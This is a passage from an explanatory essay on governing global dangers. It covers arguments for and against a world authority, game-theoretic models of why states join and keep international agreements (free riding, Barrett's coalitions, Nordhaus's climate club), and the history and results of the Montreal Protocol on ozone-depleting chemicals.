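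Alexander Wendt went further in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). He defined a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, which is much more than authority over one technology. He argued that individuals and groups struggle until others recognize them as equals, and that war between separate states grows more destructive as weapons improve. In his account, these pressures push the world through a series of unstable arrangements until it reaches one that recognizes everyone. Critics such as Vaughn Shannon replied that this leaves too little room for people to choose differently. Even if Wendt is right that a world state will form, he gives no reason to think it will form before a dangerous technology arrives.

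### Would it become a despotism?

Immanuel Kant made the classic case against a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a state covering the whole world would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary league of free states. But he also wrote that a world republic was the rational goal, and that a league was a substitute for one because states would not accept anything more. John Rawls agreed with Kant about the danger, writing in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples fought for their freedom.

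Kant's point about size looks weaker today. India holds elections for more people than lived on earth in 1795, and its federal system leaves many decisions to its states. Rawls was writing about a world government with all the usual powers of a central government, so his objection does not obviously apply to a body that controls only uranium. Enforcement is still a problem, because to punish a great power, an authority needs either overwhelming force of its own, which it could use for other purposes, or the help of other great powers. The commission's 1946 report relied partly on countries' right of self-defence to deal with grave violations. An authority without an army is less likely to become despotic, but it depends on its members' willingness to fight to enforce its rules.

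In "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worried that a totalitarian world government might last a very long time. He argued that totalitarian governments have fallen partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and partly because people could see that life was better in freer countries. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries. New technology for surveillance or for extending leaders' lives could remove the other weakness. Caplan's argument is plausible, but he was guessing when he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

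Wendt would answer that a despotic world state could not last, because the people it refused to recognize would keep resisting. That is too optimistic if the government can watch everyone, since people must be able to organize before they can resist. Bostrom suggests designing surveillance systems to work only with the permission of several independent parties. He does not know how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice, and a government that already controls the world could presumably change the design.

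A world authority could do lasting damage without being cruel. Bostrom concedes that global governance could create a single point of failure and end experiments with alternatives. For example, if the authority had acted on the consultants' mistaken belief about denatured fuel, it would have leased the fuel to country after country under the same false assurance. Separate national programs also make mistakes, but they are less likely to all make the same one at once. The consultants did want to leave safer research to countries and companies so that development would stay diverse. An authority can do this wherever a failed experiment harms only the country that tried it, which is the condition Brandeis set for experiments by American states.

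### Would powerful states agree?

Even a well-designed authority needs the consent of the states with the most to lose. The Baruch Plan came after a world war and two atomic bombings, when the public was frightened and governments were already building new international institutions. Those conditions made a radical proposal official American policy, but Stalin still did not accept it, and most American officials remained unwilling to risk giving up their country's atomic advantage.

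Bostrom calls it shaky ground to rely on a clearer danger to change governments' minds, because the United States and the Soviet Union lived with the threat of annihilation for decades and still kept most of their weapons. If the first country to use a more dangerous technology would gain more from it, governments could also have stronger reasons to refuse.

If states will not consent to a world authority, the alternative is to force them. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join an international authority. Bostrom notes that, under his hypothesis, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. But trying to impose them could start the kind of war that the authority is meant to prevent.

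### When one outsider is enough

Without a world authority, some countries or groups will stay outside any agreement. How much this matters depends on whether one outsider can cause a catastrophe alone. Suppose ten outsiders each independently have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent a year. If nine of them join and their risk drops to zero, the total falls to 1 percent.

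So an agreement that misses one actor can still remove about nine-tenths of the yearly risk. But it cannot make the world safe for long, because the remaining risk of 1 percent a year adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years. With all ten actors outside the agreement, the probability of a catastrophe in that time is more than 99 percent. Bostrom makes the general point that as more actors become able to do something independently, the probability that at least one will do it approaches certainty.

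Partial coverage is worth much less when each outsider is very dangerous:

| Actors outside | Yearly risk if each has a 1% chance | Yearly risk if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% |

If each non-member has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, every new member reduces the total risk by about the same amount. If that chance is 50 percent, recruiting half of the non-members barely reduces the risk, and even a single remaining non-member leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster every year. Climate change is different because its harm is cumulative.

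The calculation assumes all outsiders are equally dangerous, but the careful ones may be the most willing to join. Suppose nine of the ten each have a yearly chance of 0.1 percent and the tenth has one of 5 percent, for a combined risk of about 5.9 percent. If the nine careful actors join and the reckless one stays out, the risk falls only to 5 percent, even though the agreement covers 90 percent of the actors.

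It also assumes that their risks are independent and do not change. If all ten would fail together for the same reason, their combined risk would be 1 percent, the same as for one of them. Leakage could make the last outsider more dangerous by pushing customers and specialists toward it. But an outsider that had been racing against nine rivals might take fewer risks once they slowed down.

Members are not perfectly safe in reality either. A terrorist can live in a country that has signed every treaty, and a government can cheat. But an agreement may protect people from outsiders if its members control something that outsiders need. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers would not need their own machines. This would help only as long as nobody else could build the machines.

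A world authority would bring its own risk. Suppose that it eliminated the danger from all ten outsiders but might become a permanent despotism, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe. With no agreement in place, the authority would reduce the total risk if its yearly chance of becoming a despotism was below 9.6 percent. If a partial agreement had already brought in nine of the ten, that chance would have to be below 1 percent.

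## Why would states join an agreement and keep to it?

Without a world authority, nobody can make a state join an agreement or stop it from leaving, so each government has to see membership as worthwhile. The main obstacle is free riding.

Suppose 100 identical states share a danger. Any of them can take a precaution that costs it 10 units and brings 3 units of benefit to every state, including itself. The total benefit is 300 units, but the state that takes the precaution gets only 3 of them, so it loses 7. If all 100 take the precaution, each gains 290, yet any one of them could gain 7 more by stopping while the others carried on. If every government reasons this way, no state takes the precaution and they all miss out on the gain. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

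Carbon dioxide also does most of its damage outside the country that emits it. If a ton does $25 of damage worldwide, about $4 of that falls on the United States, according to the estimates used in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015). A US government that cared only about Americans would therefore act as if a ton did $4 of damage. If all governments thought like this, the average carbon price would be about 12 percent of the level that is best for the world.

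### Why selfish governments build institutions

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) assumed that governments are selfish and asked why they cooperate anyway. The United States dominated the world economy after 1945 and sponsored its main institutions for trade and money. Keohane argued that these institutions could survive the decline of American dominance because their members found them useful, although some scholars expected them to decay.

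Keohane began with an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. In Coase's example, soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. Even if the factory has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead. Governments should be able to settle their problems in the same way if they have clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining. They have none of these, so in Keohane's view they create institutions to supply part of what is missing.

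The most important thing an institution offers states is information. A buyer who can't tell a sound used car from a bad one won't pay the full price of a sound one, so some good deals never happen. Governments have similar doubts about one another's promises. An institution gives them an agreed standard for judging each member's conduct, and its staff can collect information and share it with all members. Secretive governments may lose out on agreements because others can't tell how committed they are.

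Institutions also make bargaining easier. Members settle the basic rules once instead of reopening them in every negotiation, their officials get to know one another, and a government can trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.

Finally, institutions make reciprocity possible. A government that expects to deal with the same partners for years can cooperate as long as they do and retaliate when they stop. Keohane imagines a government whose manufacturers of nuts and bolts want protection from imports. A quota might be worthwhile on its own, but it would break the trade rules, and other countries could respond by closing their markets to that country's semiconductors.

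He did not rely heavily on retaliation, though. Retaliating burdens the state that does it, and each victim of a violation would prefer that another victim retaliate. When he wrote, GATT members had used the agreement's formal retaliation provisions only once, with no effect. He thought reputation mattered more, because a government that breaks its word will find it harder to make agreements later. He also argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the conditions that produced them.

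Keohane's argument explains cooperation on trade and finance better than cooperation against a shared danger. Only members of the International Monetary Fund can borrow from it, whereas a state that stays out of a climate agreement gets the same climate as the states that join. His argument also depends on a small number of governments watching one another closely, and he did not calculate how small that number has to be.

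### How large can a self-enforcing agreement be?

Barrett modelled when agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998) reached a similar conclusion in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, using a simpler model that the example of 100 states above illustrates.

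In a simple model, each of N states can act at a cost c to give every state a benefit b. No state will act alone because b is less than c, but the world gains whenever one acts because c is less than Nb. States first decide whether to join an agreement. The members then choose together what is best for them as a group, while outsiders each act in their own interest and so do nothing.

If k states have joined and all of them act, each gains kb and loses c. They will therefore act only if kb is at least c. The stable agreement is the smallest one that meets this condition, so it has c/b members, rounded up to a whole number.

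With c = 10 and b = 3, c/b is about 3.33, so the agreement has four members. Each gets 12 units of benefit at a cost of 10, a gain of 2. If one left, the other three would stop, because each would get only 9 at a cost of 10. The state that left would lose its gain of 2, so no member leaves. An outsider already gets 12 at no cost. If it joined, it would get 15 at a cost of 10, a gain of only 5, so it stays out. In any agreement with more than four members, a member would have no reason to remain, because the others would carry on without it.

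If the benefit is 0.15 instead of 3, 67 states are needed to make the precaution worthwhile, and all 67 must continue taking part to sustain it.

| | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 4 | 67 |
| Gain to each member | 2 | 0.05 |
| Gain to each outsider | 12 | 10.05 |
| World's gain from the agreement | 1,160 | 335 |
| World's gain if all 100 acted | 29,000 | 500 |
| Share of the possible gain | 4% | 67% |

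The agreement with 67 members achieves less than the one with four because it had so little to achieve. The four-member agreement leaves 27,840 units of possible gain unrealized.

According to Barrett, the international system can sustain full cooperation among all countries only when the gains are "small," which makes cooperation on large problems harder to sustain. A member stays in an agreement because it expects the others to stop cooperating if it leaves. When the benefit is large, a handful of states can profit from acting by themselves, so everyone knows they would carry on after a departure, and the threat to stop isn't credible. The threat is credible when the benefit is small, because the members barely break even.

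The model is crude because real states can do a little or a lot, and members of an agreement usually do more as it grows. An example by Barrett, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), allows for this. Ten states choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. With no agreement, each state cuts 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. The stable agreement has three members, which each cut 120 units and get 4,600, while the seven outsiders each get 6,200. An outsider that joined as a fourth member would get only 5,600. The agreement secures about 12 percent of what all ten could gain by cooperating fully.

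Later theorists have mostly confirmed that voluntary agreements stay small. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that only two or three states typically join without some extra incentive. Models that allow for differences between states can produce large agreements, but mainly by including states that have little to contribute.

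Whether states join an agreement and keep to it depends on what they expect to happen if they leave. In Barrett's model, a state assumes that the remaining members will then do whatever is best for themselves. If each state instead expects its departure to make the whole agreement collapse, even an agreement that includes every state can hold. Grabisch and colleagues describe a middle position, in which a state considers which others might follow it out. No theory can establish which of these outcomes governments actually expect.

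### Joining and complying

A state can also join and then cheat. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments mostly keep their treaties because they accept an obligation to do so, and that formal sanctions contribute little. Barrett tested how much such an obligation would help by assuming that every member always keeps its promises. In his basic model, the agreement gained no members, because states obliged to keep the treaties they join are still free not to join.

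He also found that a threat strong enough to keep states from leaving an agreement is strong enough to keep them from cheating, because the most harm a cheat can do is to behave as if it had left. This holds only if the other members can see what the cheat is doing. When they can't, they need ways to verify that others are keeping the agreement.

### Is free riding really the problem?

Free-rider theory has done poorly in at least one direct test, although it seems to explain why climate agreements have achieved so little. If governments are free riding, larger countries should have stricter policies, because more of the benefit of their own cuts stays at home. They should also be more willing to join agreements. In a model in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country gains from joining only if the other members have a combined population no more than twice its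 own. The study compared countries' actual carbon prices in 2020 and found no clear sign that larger countries set higher ones.

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger made a broader objection in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that governments adopt or drop climate policies mainly because of domestic conflict between the industries and voters who would gain and those who would lose, and pay little attention to whether other countries are free riding.

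Both objections weaken the claim that free riding explains present policy. They do less to weaken the claim that free riding would limit a much more demanding agreement, because most governments have never tried a policy expensive enough for the temptation to free ride to matter much. Domestic politics also affects which remedies work. For example, a foreign tariff gives exporters a reason to lobby their own government to join.

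### Making it costly to stay out

The simplest remedy is to penalize outsiders. In the first example, a state that leaves a large agreement saves the cost (c = 10) and loses its own benefit (b = 3), for a net gain of 7. If outsiders face a penalty t of at least c − b, which is 7 here, a state gains nothing by leaving. All 100 states can then be members, and each gains 290.

Penalties therefore suit large problems, where voluntary agreements do worst. The threat of a 7-unit penalty secures a gain of 290 for every state, whereas the second example needs a penalty of 9.85 to secure a gain of only 5.

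But a small club can rarely impose a large penalty. Suppose that each member imposes a tariff that costs each outsider 0.1 units, and that joining costs 7. Four members can inflict a loss of only 0.4, which is too little to make an outsider join. Joining becomes worthwhile only when the club has 70 members. Members leave if the club is smaller than that, and the remaining outsiders join if it is larger, so the same penalty can produce a club of four or a club of 100, depending on how many states start it.

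The calculation also takes for granted that the members will impose the penalty and that doing so costs them nothing.

### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known attempt to apply this idea is Nordhaus's proposed club, whose members would keep a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on imports from everyone else. He built a computer model of 15 countries and regions with figures for their emissions, trade, climate damage and costs of cutting emissions. He tried four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 percent. For each of the 44 combinations, he looked for a stable club, meaning one that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving.

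No region joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. With a tariff, the outcome depended on how much the club demanded:

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if every region joins | What it takes to get regions to join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of about 2% brings in everyone |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of about 2% brings in everyone |
| $50 | 36% | At 2%, about three regions join; at 5%, the club achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
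| $100 | 72% | At 9%, about four regions join; even 10% does not bring in everyone |

Suppose the price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined. By his figures, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with a tariff of 4 percent. Most of that difference comes from the tariffs it would collect, as a member, on goods from the remaining outsiders. This part of the reward shrinks as the club grows, but even if every other region had joined and the tariff were 2 percent, leaving would cost the United States about $10 billion a year.

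The club breaks down at $100 a ton because the tariff on non-members does not rise with the carbon price. A large country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage would, acting alone, set a carbon price of $2.50 when global damage is $25 a ton and $10 when it is $100. To join, it has to raise its price to $25 in the first case and to $100 in the second, and the second increase is far more expensive. At $100, many regions prefer to pay the tariff, which leaves a smaller club whose tariffs hurt non-members less.

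The average region joined in 68 percent of the 40 combinations with a tariff. Canada joined in 88 percent, the EU in 83 percent, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent, India in 53 percent and South Africa in 45 percent. Economies that use a lot of carbon and trade little were the hardest to attract. Nordhaus also started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and no penalty, and the agreement collapsed every time.

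### Would members carry out the threat?

These results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus proposed changing international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the World Trade Organization normally decides by consensus, so the countries that expected to pay the tariffs would have to agree to the change. He warned of a serious danger to world trade, which governments should accept only if the climate benefits were clearly worth it.

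Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, pointed out that trade penalties must be severe to change a government's mind, but the more severe they are, the less anyone believes that other governments will impose them. If the countries facing the penalties think the agreement is unfair, the penalties may start a trade war.

Threats work in some trade disputes. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against the tariffs. The EU prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that could decide the next presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs in late 2003, just before the EU's were due to begin. Barrett explains that the WTO lets the injured party impose the punishment, so the party with the most reason to act has the power to do so.

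The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit depended, in effect, on the offending country's cooperation. A country that emitted 100 tons too much had to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could hold out for a generous one. It could also fail to comply again and carry the penalty forward.

In Nordhaus's club, members have a reason to carry out their threat of tariffs on outsiders, because small tariffs make members richer. The model assumes that foreign sellers will lower their prices to keep their customers, and so bear part of the cost. But in *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein reported that American buyers had paid almost all of the cost of the tariffs that the United States imposed in 2018. China, the EU and others also retaliated.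 The American tariffs ranged from 10 to 50 percent, many times higher than those Nordhaus had in mind, so they do not refute his model, but they suggest that members might have to pay something to punish outsiders, and that outsiders would retaliate.

Other economists have reached more hopeful results. In *The Strategic Value of Carbon Tariffs* (2016), Christoph Böhringer, Jared Carbone and Thomas Rutherford let outsiders choose between cutting emissions, retaliating and ignoring the tariff. The threat was still credible in their model, and it led some outsiders to cut emissions. They studied tariffs based on the carbon emitted in making each product, which Nordhaus had rejected because they miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

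Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour found in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025) that carbon tariffs alone reduced emissions only modestly, whereas a club with the kind of penalty Nordhaus proposed could reduce them a great deal, depending on which countries started it. In *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021), Nordhaus extended his own model to many periods and concluded that deep cuts would need both penalties and rapid progress in clean technology.

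These are all calculations of what governments would do if they followed their economic interests, and no government has tested them. The Group of Seven founded the Climate Club in December 2022, but it has no common carbon price and does not penalize outsiders. The ozone agreement does penalize non-members by banning trade with them in the restricted chemicals, but this is a much narrower penalty than a tariff on all imports.

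### Paying states to join

Members can also offer money. In the first example, the four members could pay a fifth state 7 units to take the precaution. Each would contribute 1.75 and receive 3 in extra benefit. The fifth state would be no worse off, and everyone else would gain.

But the fifth state ends up with 12 units and each of the four that paid it with 3.25. Each of the four would rather be in its position, so states have a reason to hold out for payment instead of joining early. Nordhaus identifies another danger, which is that a new majority can overturn any division of the gains. Suppose three countries can gain 300 units by cooperating and a majority decides how to divide them. An equal split gives each 100, but two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a still better deal. He therefore left payments out of his club,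 although he would excuse very poor countries from its obligations.

Payments between states work better when the states differ, because it is then clearer who should pay. If a rich country has much to lose from a danger and a poor country can't afford the precaution, neither is likely to want to swap the roles of payer and recipient. Under the ozone agreement, for example, rich countries covered poorer countries' compliance costs through a fund.

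A deposit combines payment with a penalty. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* describes a scheme in which countries pay into a common fund and get money back according to how much they cut their emissions. Grabisch and colleagues found that charging states a fee to leave can increase the number of states in a stable agreement. The weakness of deposits is that a state unwilling to risk losing one can decline to pay it.

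### Waiting for enough members

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states ratify them, and in theory this rule can solve the whole problem. If the agreement in the first example needs all 100 states to ratify it, each state knows that it would lose 290 units by refusing, so none has a reason to refuse.

But suppose 99 states have ratified and one refuses. The 99 could go ahead without it and gain 287 each. They would be foolish to give that up on principle, and the state that refused knows it. A threshold above four is therefore hard to believe unless the members can bind themselves not to lower it. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, and he suspects that in most cases the clause setting that minimum mainly helps states coordinate. This is still useful because a government may be willing to join but afraid of being the only one.

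Conditional offers have a poor record in climate policy. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy that would apply if other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto conference, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if the others did the same, but settled for 8 percent.

### Punishing defectors over time

Governments deal with one another year after year, so they can make threats that would be impossible in a single decision. Suppose all 100 states take the precaution every year and agree that if anyone stops, everyone stops for good. A state that defects gains 7 in the first year but loses 290 in every later year, so no patient government would defect.

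The threat is hard to believe, however, because every other state would also lose 290 a year by carrying it out. After a defection, they would all do better to forgive and start again. Barrett therefore considered a milder rule, under which the defector must take the precaution alone for a year before everyone resumes. During that year, each of the others gets 3 units instead of the 290 it could have had by forgiving at once. They will want to carry out the punishment only if there are no more than four states, including the defector, which is the same limit as in the model without repetition.

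In *A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (2008), Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi got around the limit by having only a few states punish a defector. With the numbers used here, three are enough. If they stop cooperating for a year, the defector loses 9 units, more than the 7 it gained. Each of the three saves 10 and loses 9, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. In theory, all 100 states can then cooperate indefinitely. But the other 96, which did nothing wrong, also lose 9 each. They would press the three to stop the punishment, and might pay them to.

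Repeated interaction makes large agreements possible but not certain. It works best when states are patient, can detect defection quickly and can punish the defector without hurting everyone else. Trade meets the last condition much better than climate does, because a country can raise tariffs against one partner but can't exclude that partner from the benefits of lower emissions.

### Making the precaution cheaper

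A state is tempted to free ride only while acting costs it more than it gains for itself. Suppose a precaution initially costs 10 units and brings the state that adopts it a benefit of 3, but the cost falls by 0.1 units with each adoption. After 70 states have adopted it, the cost to the next one is 3, which equals its own benefit, and the cost keeps falling from there. The agreement therefore only has to get the first 70 states to adopt the precaution, because the rest will do so without any treaty, penalty or payment.

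Governments in Germany and elsewhere subsidized solar power heavily when it was expensive. Manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as sales grew, and prices fell by roughly 90 percent in the 2010s. Many countries now build solar farms because they are the cheapest source of electricity available. But some countries had to pay for the early subsidies, even though they got only part of the benefit.

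This remedy works only when the safer option can become cheap enough that states would choose it for their own benefit, so it does not help when a state would gain by doing something dangerous however cheap the alternative becomes. Negotiators who have none of these tools can still attract members by asking less of them. Barrett (2002) argues in *Consensus Treaties* that a broad agreement with modest demands is sometimes the better choice.

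## How did the ozone agreement grow from a few countries to all?

The ozone agreement began with modest demands and about two dozen signatories. Today every country belongs to it, and its members have almost stopped making the chemicals it restricts. Its designers used a minimum membership requirement, trade penalties, payments and pressure for cheaper substitutes, so it is a good test of whether these remedies work outside economists' models.

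### From a theory to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in Nature about CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so Molina and Rowland concluded that the chemicals would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle that leaves the chlorine free to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

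Nobody had yet observed CFCs depleting the ozone layer, and the chemical industry disputed the theory that they would. But CFCs in spray cans were easy to replace because other propellants were cheap, and Sweden, Norway and Canada restricted CFC sprays at around the same time as the United States. The European Community did less, cutting the use of CFCs in sprays by 30 percent and capping its production capacity well above what its factories were making.

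International negotiations began in 1981. The countries with bans wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the Community wanted a worldwide cap on capacity. Each side was proposing the policy it already had at home. They could not agree, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) describes the convention as a commitment to cooperate on monitoring, research and data exchange.

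In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Scientists established that CFCs caused the loss only after governments had finished negotiating the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987.

Members agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. They also agreed to freeze consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Under the treaty text in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), two-thirds of the members voting could cancel the 50 percent cut if they also accounted for two-thirds of consumption.

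### Why countries joined

The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications from members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. Without the consumption requirement, it could have taken effect among countries that hardly used CFCs. With it, each large user knew that most of the market would face the same limits. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed. By then, 29 countries and the European Community, which together accounted for over 80 percent of consumption, had ratified it.

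Members also restricted trade with non-members. From 1990 they could not import the listed chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained them. The way the treaty counted consumption added to the pressure. The treaty text (FCDO, 1990) defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that sold half its CFCs abroad counted only the half it kept. But from 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so each ton sold to a non-member used up part of the seller's own allowance. In 1990 governments went further and agreed to ban these exports from 1993.

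Under the protocol's trade restrictions, a country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. The restrictions also limited leakage, because a CFC factory that moved to a non-member could not sell its output back to members. The threat of these restrictions was more credible than the threat of a tariff on all imports, because they did little harm to members' own producers. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it was following the protocol's limits.

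Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), counted South Korea among the countries that the trade rules had helped persuade to join. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992. The effect of the trade rules is hard to separate from other reasons for joining, though, because governments began offering poorer countries money at about the same time.

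The original protocol offered developing countries only extra time. A country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could wait ten years before following the timetable, and could increase its use in the meantime. Producers elsewhere could exceed their limits by up to 15 percent of their 1986 output, partly to supply developing countries.

China and India still refused to join. They used few CFCs but expected to build many refrigerators, and they did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. If each of their more than 1.8 billion people had used 0.3 kilograms a year, the two countries would have used about 550,000 tons annually, roughly half of world use in 1986. By staying out, they could have undone much of the cut that everyone else was making.

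At a meeting in London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' "incremental costs," the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment only because of the protocol, the fund can pay for that equipment, but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if other large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

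Membership became universal in September 2009, when Timor-Leste ratified. The protocol now has 198 parties, including the European Union.

### How the rules became stricter

The 1987 limits would not have saved the ozone layer. Even with CFC use halved, chlorine would have kept building up, because the gases stay in the air for decades. The protocol's designers expected to revise it and required members to review the limits at least every four years using expert assessments.

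Separate panels assess the atmospheric science, the effects on health and the environment, and the available technology. Many of the technology experts have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals. This creates a conflict of interest, but the experts also knew which substitutes worked. Edward Parson argued in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that they solved practical problems for one another while writing their reports, and that this sped up the changes they were assessing.

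Members can act on the panels' advice through amendments or adjustments. An amendment can add a new chemical, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment can tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, and it binds every member without further ratification. The London meeting adopted both. Its adjustments took effect in March 1991, but its amendment did not take effect until August 1992. In London, rich countries agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, apart from a few exempted uses. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought that deadline forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

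If efforts to reach consensus fail, a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developed and developing members can adopt an adjustment. This is a large formal transfer of authority, since a country can face a stricter limit that it voted against. But according to Sollberger and colleagues, members had never held a vote on anything under the protocol as of July 2026. The possibility of losing a vote may make governments more willing to compromise, though it is hard to tell how much.

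The agreement also treats members that miss their targets more mildly than its rules might suggest. Under a procedure that governments adopted in 1992, a committee looks into the case and recommends a response, and a country can report its own problems. In 1995 Russia said it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other members supported international aid for its conversion while restricting its exports of the chemicals, and Russia ended CFC production in 2000.

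In November 2025, members suspended a country's trading rights under the protocol for the first time, barring North Korea from trading hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These chemicals do less damage to ozone than CFCs and had replaced them in many uses. The same meeting adopted nine decisions on compliance in all (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The long wait for a suspension fits the view that members comply mainly because they receive help and want to avoid embarrassment, although most also had little reason to cheat once substitutes were cheap.

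### What the agreement has achieved

The Ozone Secretariat, which supports the protocol's work, says that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds much more slowly. The UN weather agency's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* says that levels of these substances over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

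Those dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, attributed the 2026 hole's size to unusual weather and said the hole would have been even larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their peak levels.

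The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that the protocol and its later changes would prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The protocol also helped the climate, mostly as a by-product, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, cites an estimate that the original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Paul Young and colleagues calculated in 2021 that unchecked ultraviolet light would also have stunted plants, leaving more carbon dioxide in the air and adding another 0.5 to 1°C of warming by the end of the century. All these figures depend on a guess about how much CFC use would have grown without a treaty.

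The protocol has a growing gap. It exempts chemicals that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other products, because experts expected this use to decline and only about 0.5 percent of the material to escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 percent now escapes, which could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Members discussed the exemption in November 2025 but could not agree on what to do.

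### The CFC-11 episode

Countries report their own production and trade under the protocol, so a government that doesn't know about an illegal factory, or avoids finding out, can file a report that leaves out its output. Scientists can check the global total by measuring the air, because CFCs have no significant natural source and spread throughout the atmosphere.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had slowed by about half after 2012. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, so the decline should have stayed steady or sped up. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11, but they could not plausibly explain such an increase without new production. Measurements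 in Hawaii suggested that the additional emissions came from eastern Asia.

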